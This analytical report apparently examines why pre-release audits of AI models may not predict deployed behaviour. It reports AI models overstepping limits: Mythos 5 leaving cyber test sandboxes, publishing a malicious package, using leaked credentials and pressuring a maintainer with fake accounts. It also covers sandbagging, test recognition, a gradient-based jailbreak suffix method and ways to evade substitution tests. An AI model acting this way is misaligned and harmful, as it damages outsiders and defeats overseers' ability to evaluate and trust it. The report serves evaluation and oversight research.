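In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering. On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Wider testing later showed that this instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

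All three changes were in the product around the model. The weights were not at fault, so a white-box audit during this episode would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests also didn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because some staff were not using the public version.

Protections can also sit outside the weights. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm, and that the company dealt with this largely by changing the model's instructions on its website, claude.ai. Someone who tested the website might therefore miss a fault that anyone studying the weights would find. A business that uses the model with its own instructions may not get the fix. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap at OpenAI. GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website referred users to help 40 times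 as often as what was supposedly the same model through the API.

One name can cover different versions of a model even within one company's products. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that the model would give more reliable and more focused answers in ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the model did not change in Codex and ChatGPT Work. An audit report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have to state which version the auditor tested.

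New tools and memory can change the effects of a chatbot's responses. A chatbot that could only write a harmful program may be able to run it once it has a tool for executing code. Memory gives every user a slightly different system. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An auditor who opens a fresh account will not see the effects of accumulated memory.

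Filters raise a harder problem, because a developer can alter answers without telling anyone. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that safeguards would make answers less effective for requests about developing advanced AI models, and that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The methods were prompt modification, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. This kind of fine-tuning typically trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Researchers were furious, and by 11 June the company had promised to make the safeguards visible (Willison, 2026).

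Anthropic disclosed this safeguard, but an auditor who hadn't been told about it would probably have missed it in a test of 250 ordinary requests. The chance that even one of them would trigger it is 1 − 0.9997²⁵⁰, or about 7%. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the safeguard plausibly contradicted Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, including that it should be open about any failure to help. The auditor could therefore have reported correctly that the model complied with the constitution, yet misled everyone about the service, because the service also included the safeguard.

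*Quantization* is a form of compression that stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several open models with compressed copies. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Compression lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's mathematics score more, from 20.4% to 15.2%. These tests measure ability, so a similar average score doesn't show that a compressed model refuses the same requests. The auditor would have to test that separately.

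Customers who fine-tune a model create new weights that the original auditor never saw. The effects are hard to confine to the intended task. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and found that after only 42 training steps its continuations of Wikipedia articles had changed too.

Finally, an unchanged model may turn out to be more capable than the auditor thought. Somebody may find a better prompt or let the model think for longer. Anthropic observes that longer thinking generally gives better output, so an auditor who measured a dangerous ability at medium effort has probably underestimated what a user can get at the highest setting.

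### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders can't see most of these changes unless the developer announces them. But they can collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the audited model, then check whether both sets could have come from the same model. Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for this. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model will differ. The test therefore has to determine whether answers differ more between the two sets than within each set.

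Let P be the distribution of answers from the trusted copy and Q the distribution from the service. The auditor sends both the same prompts with the same settings. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, then measures how far apart the two are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(z, v)]

Here z and z′ are independent samples from P, v and v′ are independent samples from Q, and E means the average. The function k measures how alike two samples are. Gao and colleagues set k to zero if the samples answer different prompts, and otherwise to the number of positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).

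Suppose the trusted copy answers one prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers it with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The copy's two answers have the same word in two positions, and so do the service's. The four pairs made of one answer from each match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the copy and the service were identical, it would be zero on average.

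To find out whether 3 is large, the auditor can use a *permutation test*, which means pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two new sets, and calculating the statistic again. If both sources are the same model, the original division was arbitrary too and should not stand out. Four answers can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which give 3, 0 and −3. The real division gives the highest value, but it would do so by luck one time in three, and a p-value of one in three is far too high to accuse anyone. With hundreds of answers and perhaps a thousand reshuffles, the auditor can reject the idea that the sources are the same if fewer than 5% of the reshuffles give a value as high as the real one.

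The *power* of a test is the share of real changes that it catches. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% against compression and *watermarking*, in which a provider adjusts word choices so that it can later recognise its own text. They then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights that Meta had published. Some were further from them than an entirely different model would have been. No single audit cost more than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results in advance.)

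About a third of the services were running something measurably different from the published model. This doesn't mean that those services were less safe or that anyone was cheating. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding tasks.

The test also needs a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models like GPT or Claude. They can compare today's answers with last month's, which shows whether the service has changed, but not whether last month's version was the one that passed the audit. An auditor with access before release could check this by saving answers to a secret set of prompts and repeating those prompts later, which would add little work to any audit.

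### Evasion and false alarms

A dishonest provider can make the test much weaker by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this for a share ρ of requests, the formula implies that MMD² shrinks to ρ² times its full value, so 20% substitution leaves only 4% of the signal. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance at this level. For smaller models, it rarely detected compression even when every answer came from the compressed copy, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

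Tests for substitution can also wrongly flag honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own randomness settings, default instructions and software, usually without documenting them, so a comparison with one reference set-up can make an ordinary choice look like a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test designed to tell the two apart. It flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small changes in randomness, but also 61% of changes in reasoning effort, where the model was the same. Those last flags are false alarms to someone looking for fraud, but they are probably useful to a safety auditor, given how a change in effort affected Claude Code.

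Changes to a model are far easier to detect with access to its word probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token at a time and track the average probability of each possible token. Their method can detect one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, it needs grey-box access, which the provider can withdraw. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025, four, including Anthropic, returned no probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore looks for an equally cheap method that needs only black-box access. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the MMD test to AI agents by comparing which tools they choose for a task, which matters more to an auditor than the agents' wording.

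A test that detects a single step of fine-tuning can be too sensitive, because a change that small almost never matters and a developer that updates a model every few weeks would set off the test constantly. Auditors can use these tests to decide when to examine a system, but not to measure how dangerous it is.

### Fingerprints and sealed hardware

A stronger approach is to check the weights themselves. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. An auditor could compute the hash of the weights at the end of an audit and publish it without exposing the developer's secrets.

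The auditor then needs evidence that the computers serving the public have loaded a file with that hash, which *hardware attestation* can provide. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot alter. The chip computes a hash of what has been loaded there and signs it with a key built into the hardware. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. Cai and colleagues call this the most robust defence against substitution and note that Nvidia's recent AI chips support it. They ran a small model on one such chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection made the first word of an answer arrive 16% later but reduced total text output by less than 3%. The experiment didn't cover running a model across many chips at once, as the largest models do.

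Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Providers have to agree to the method, and outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Outsiders also need to inspect the software that runs the model, which most companies keep private. A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but such proofs are still impractical for large models. Gao and colleagues cite an attempt that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

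Even perfect attestation of the weights would not prove that the rest of the system was unchanged. Throughout March and April 2026, Claude Code's users could have checked a valid fingerprint for Opus 4.6 while the product around the model had problems. The hidden safeguards in Fable 5 could have worked without changing the original weights file, since a steering vector alters the activations and light fine-tuning can add a separate file. A provider could also attest some of its computers and send part of the traffic to others, unless every answer came with its own proof. A mismatch may also be innocent, because a compressed copy has a different hash from the original. The auditor therefore has to examine and fingerprint the version that customers will use.

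A developer could extend the fingerprint to cover instructions, filters and other software. This would close some of these gaps, but even correcting a typo would break the match. The auditor would know that something had changed but would still have to find out what.

### When to reopen the weights

Laws have their own tests for when a modification is substantial. On technical grounds, a change justifies another white-box audit if it alters the model's internal computation and a conclusion of the earlier audit depended on that computation. Suppose an auditor fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and concluded that safety training had removed a dangerous ability rather than suppressed it. If the developer retrains the model, an auditor has to repeat the experiment, because the model's ordinary answers won't show whether the ability is gone. But if the auditor only measured how often the model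 refused, a new black-box test is enough to update the figure.

| Change after release | What happens to the earlier audit | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the model | Findings about internals and behaviour may both lapse | New black-box tests, and a white-box audit of conclusions that relied on the internals |
| Steering vectors or extra weights | As with retraining, though the original file is unchanged | As with retraining |
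| New instructions, filters or reasoning effort | Findings about the weights stand, but measured rates may not | Black-box tests of the whole system |
| New tools or memory | Findings about the weights stand, but new harms become possible | Black-box tests with the tools, and on accounts with a history |
| Compression | Abilities often change little; the effect on refusals needs measuring | Black-box safety tests of the compressed copy |
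| Customer fine-tunes the model | Findings may lapse for that customer's version | Black-box tests of that version |
| Better ways to draw out abilities | Estimates of ability may be too low | New capability tests, white-box if the method requires it |

Most of the changes in the table call for black-box tests, and those changes also seem to be the more frequent ones. Anthropic made three consequential changes to Claude Code in about six weeks, while OpenAI retrained GPT-4o about every ten weeks. Both companies published these details because something had gone wrong, so the two cases are weak evidence about the industry. Still, someone who argues for white-box audits after release simply because "the system keeps changing" is relying mainly on changes that a white-box audit wouldn't detect.

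Retraining is the exception, and the size of the update matters. Nobody has established how much fine-tuning a model can undergo before conclusions about its internals stop holding. Until someone does, auditors will have to judge case by case, and they need to know what the developer did. A change log would often be more useful for this than another look at the weights. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the product's system prompt, and built tools to make such changes easier to review. If outside auditors could see records of these changes, they would know which ones to test themselves.

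## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

Even if a system's weights, instructions, filters and tools stay exactly as they were when it passed an audit, the findings may never have been a good guide to how it would behave in use. The auditor saw thousands of answers under test conditions, and the public will ask for millions under other conditions.

### What a clean result proves

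If an auditor runs n tests and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance of failure on any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95% confidence can reject any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, so the highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

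Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but these tests can't establish that. The auditor would need 30 million clean tests, as many requests as the public makes in three days, to lower the limit to one failure a day. How much this matters depends on the type of failure, since one set of working instructions for a nerve agent could do far more harm than 3,000 clumsy refusals a day.

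Real tests are also seldom independent. For an assessment of several security incidents published in September 2026, Anthropic measured one kind of faulty reasoning with 12 scenarios, each run five times. Running a scenario five times is close to repeating the same test, so the assessment sampled only 12 of the situations a model might meet. If a model passed all 60 runs, the formula would give a limit of 5%, but the exact limit for 12 clean results is 22%.

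A bigger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The formula bounds the failure rate only for requests like those in the test set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, point out that test sets may cover too few uses, and that testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble. Such prompts are good for finding faults, but the resulting failure rate applies to an unusual set of requests. Vadlamani and colleagues add that teachers planning lessons and software developers use the same model in very different ways, so one overall failure rate may not be accurate for either group.

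Rates of misbehaviour also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the developer's instructions in those months, so changes in what people asked may explain only part of this variation.

Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them (71) later left the market for safety reasons, received the agency's most serious warning or prompted a safety alert. The first such event typically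 came about four years after approval. Doctors usually discover these problems from what happens to patients, without anyone re-examining the molecule, so the comparison supports monitoring AI systems in use more clearly than it supports re-examining their weights. The comparison also understates the weakness of AI tests, because an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a patient's liver reacts the same way inside a trial as outside it.

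### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to look for mentions of being tested in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Charnock and colleagues cite the rise in o3's mentions from 2% to over 20%. That rise came during reinforcement learning, a phase of training that rewards a model for good results.

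Williams and colleagues used three measures on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. In the first, they showed complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or ordinary use. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

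The second measure was how often GPT-5.2 wrote, while doing the task, that someone was testing its *alignment*, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers also found *metagaming*, which is reasoning about the oversight process, in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

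A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. But a model may also notice a test without writing about it. An auditor who sees only text would miss this, though white-box methods might reveal it. The share of tests that a model recognises while working is therefore uncertain, and could be anywhere between the low and high figures.

If a model can recognise tests, its failure rate in testing can be far lower than its failure rate in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves on requests that look like tests, and misbehaves on 1% of those that don't. An auditor runs 10,000 tests, of which 99% look like tests. Only the other 100 can produce a failure, and there is about a 37% chance that none of them will. In that case, the auditor reports an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If 5% of real requests also look like tests, the failure rate in use is 0.95%. At 10 million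 uses a day, that means 95,000 failures, compared with at most 3,000 under the auditor's limit. Running more tests of the same kind would turn up a few failures, but the estimated rate would still be nearly a hundred times too low.

A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. For example, a model that has learned to appear harmless might deliberately make a poor attempt at breaking into a network. The auditor would take this for a lack of skill and report that the model did not have the ability. More tests would not help if the model deliberately failed those too.

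A model may also respond to a cue that the tests don't contain. The cue might be a backdoor's trigger or simply a date after the release. If one request in a million contains it, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it, while 10 million uses a day will include it about ten times. Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can also use it at will. A combination of circumstances that no tester thought of could act as a cue in the same way, which is closer to what happened in 2026.

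Researchers studying models from 2026 have had to account for two kinds of awareness that distort results in opposite directions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from the UK's AISI. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger. A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse because it can reason that nobody will get hurt, so the test overstates the danger.

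Both kinds appeared in their simulated cybersecurity tests of eight models. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment. Anthropic's newer models recognised the purpose far more often.

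The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, and neither attempted it spontaneously. The institute declined to conclude that they never would, because the models might have recognised that they were being tested and the institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines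 installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic admits that its auditing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its rules. Anthropic had also discounted a weak signal. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one was trained on tasks designed to reward a model for accepting that it cannot proceed. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

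To find out why Mythos 5 had carried on, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with changes. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. When the researchers added stronger evidence of this just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

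The timing of instructions also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the rules was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. These results suggest that short tests can miss such failures. A tester who showed the model one piece of evidence would have found that it usually recognises the real internet, and one who ran a brief exercise that opened with the rules would have found that it usually obeys them. The failure came in a session of nearly 1,900 actions, in which the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing.

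AISI's incident in July 2026 happened under different conditions. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Willison quotes the technical report's count of 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 19 to Mythos 5, in 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

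By contrast, Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which a Claude model might have reached the internet had found only six runs that attacked outsiders. The two counts aren't comparable as rates, because Anthropic's scan covered several models and probably many runs that never went online. But they suggest that how often a model fails can depend greatly on the conditions of the test.

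In the October replay study, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary that condenses earlier work when a long task outgrows the model's working memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue, with a simulator imitating the internet, or asked it about the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it gave that answer even more often, but when allowed to continue, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

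Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they described the attack as harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question, but the gap is still a reason to distrust tests that ask a model what it would do without letting it act.

The other part of the study tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic had built a similar test that counted a wider range of severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. Four models took both tests.

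| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | 60% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst of the four models in both tests. For Mythos 5.1, though, one figure is about a hundred times the other. The wider definition explains part of this gap, and Anthropic's automated tester also actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. An auditor could reasonably use either test to decide which model needs attention, but neither test's rate is a good estimate of how often a model will misbehave in public use.

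AISI's zero results are no easier to interpret. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might go further where an attack is easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic's newer models are better aligned than Mythos 5 or only better at recognising the test.

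Neither study shows a model behaving well in tests and then badly with the public. All the incidents happened during tests in which the evaluators had asked the model to attack something and had removed safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the cybersecurity filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. But the tendency also appears outside cybersecurity. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 60% of runs.

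The incidents are also weak evidence that models hide bad behaviour from testers. Mythos 5 mostly described real systems as simulated, which is the opposite of recognising a test and behaving well. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. The one hint of selective honesty is that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers told it that operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. But the main failure was that nobody had tested the model in circumstances like these.

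Outside observers have warned against treating the summer's incidents as one phenomenon. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, whereas AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. He thought both cases lacked monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes its agents' break-in to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes a further case in October 2026, in which agents in another organisation's alignment test probed the research group's website and impersonated staff.

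### Tests built from real conversations

Supporters of a single audit can reply that auditors need better tests. Williams and colleagues propose one and measure how well it predicts behaviour after release. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An AI grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

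The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of disallowed content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. The simulation was right 84% of the time across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour that changed this much, including deception, which the older tests didn't cover. Its forecasts of the rates themselves were mostly within a factor of two to five. It also gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the simulated conversations were within 2.6 times the level for real ones.

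For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was more accurate in 9 of 20 categories. But among the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, the simulation was more accurate in 8. This makes the simulation useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model has introduced a problem, but less useful to one who wants a precise rate.

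The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. At 10 million replies a day, the developer would expect 170 cases and get 3,520.

To find the cause of the forecasting errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own time in use. Because those conversations were current, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because a developer can correct a faulty simulation more easily than predict what people will ask.

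Agents are harder to test this way because they edit files and contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. They then asked a GPT-5.4 judge to identify the real run in pairs of one real and one simulated run. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

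Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. With WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

Sampling past conversations is still likely to miss rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards. Oversampling wouldn't reveal dangers that depend on a new ability if nobody in the old conversations had asked for anything that used it. The graders also rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reason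 less openly.

The method depends on evidence from deployed systems. The test questions come from people's conversations with an earlier model, and checking a forecast requires measuring the new model's behaviour after release. An outside auditor checking the forecasts would need access to those records and the graders, but not to the model's weights.

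## What inspecting a model's internals adds, and what a second inspection could show

Even a thousand refusals don't show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is only declining to use it. Honest replies also don't show whether the model thought it was being tested. White-box methods are attempts to answer such questions, and researchers have begun to measure how well they work by planting secrets in models and asking auditors to find them.

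### What a white-box auditor does

One use of white-box access is to search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any wording will make a chatbot begin its reply to a forbidden request with "Sure, here is". Let L measure how unlikely that opening is. The auditor adds 20 filler tokens after the request and tries to lower L by changing one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million possible changes, far too many to try individually. But each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. If e is the embedding of the present token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes L by roughly

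(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

One calculation of the gradients gives this estimate for all two million swaps. The auditor tries the few hundred most promising swaps, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting filler often looks like gibberish that nobody testing by hand would have typed. Casper and colleagues also list latent-space attacks, in which the auditor changes the activations directly instead of the words. These can expose further weaknesses, though some may not correspond to anything a user could write.

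Other methods use the activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that an auditor trains to recognise something in them, such as dishonesty. The auditor tells the model to play an honest or a dishonest character making a statement, and records the activations a in each case. The auditor chooses weights u and a constant b so that the score u·a + b is high for the dishonest cases and low for the honest ones. Later, the auditor calculates the same score while the model does a real task. This works only if the activations during real deception resemble those during pretended deception, which the auditor has to check separately.

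A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* allows a more open search. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of fixed patterns, called *features*:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the features, and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is strong. If a feature associated with government regulation is strong while the model discusses an unrelated subject, the auditor can investigate why. Some newer tools produce words directly. An *activation oracle*, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

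An auditor can also use the steering vectors described earlier to change the activations and observe the effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them. A black-box auditor would have seen only that score. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

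Auditors can use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities. They train the model on a very small number of correct solutions and check whether its score rises more than such a small amount of training could explain. One worked example won't teach organic chemistry to a model that knows none, but it may be enough to make a model that already knows the subject stop concealing it.

### Games with planted secrets

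In an *auditing game*, one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In Anthropic's 2025 game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

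The game shows that auditors with a great deal of access do better than auditors with very little, but it can't show how much of the advantage came from the weights, because the winners also had outside-the-box access. The training data held incriminating documents, and the winners used sparse autoencoders largely to search them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, made the auditors' task harder by including innocent models. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password. Cedar had 70 billion weights and imitated a model with 8 billion, including its mistakes. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were innocent, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching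 languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was the 8-billion-weight model with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors, or blue team, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read activations but not use gradients or fine-tuning. They classified one of the five models correctly, where guessing would have got two or three right on average. They accused all three innocent models and cleared one of the two guilty ones, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

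Most of this failure came from black-box methods. The blue team read transcripts for suspicious mistakes, but Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a genuinely weaker model. The team also tried many instructions to see whether a model's scores would jump, but even irrelevant ones, such as Bible verses, could raise an innocent model's scores. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, similar methods had caught one of two underperformers and produced no false accusations. They did worse this time because of the red team's improvements.

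Probes for deception did better, but the blue team barely used the results. The scores were clearly high for Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also set off the probes, in both innocent and guilty models, and one innocent model's scores looked high because the blue team had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The blue team had no good way to know that the high scores for Cedar were the right signal. An auditor who has to defend a finding to a developer would have the same problem.

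In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Their main method was to train a model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the blue team raised their estimate of the chance that it was underperforming from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one innocent model. But they ran out of time to fine-tune Yew at all, or to fine-tune Oak on a hacking exercise. They also withdrew their correct accusation against Oak, and so finished with two right out of five. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

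Fine-tuning brought out the abilities of both models that had hidden them, but it also improved models that weren't hiding any, one of which gained 10 points on a science test. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving it. Removing it may be enough for an audit of dangerous abilities. If a fine-tuned model can help make a nerve agent, that matters whether or not the model was hiding the ability before.

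This encouraging result has limits. Training on other tasks did not reliably expose selective underperformance like Oak's, and training the models not to refuse requests achieved nothing. The auditor therefore needs a correct solution to the task being tested, which may be hard to get for an ability that no trusted model or person has. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. The red team was not allowed to train its models to fool white-box detectors, but a dishonest developer could do so. One blue team and ten models across both games are also too few to calculate a reliable success rate.

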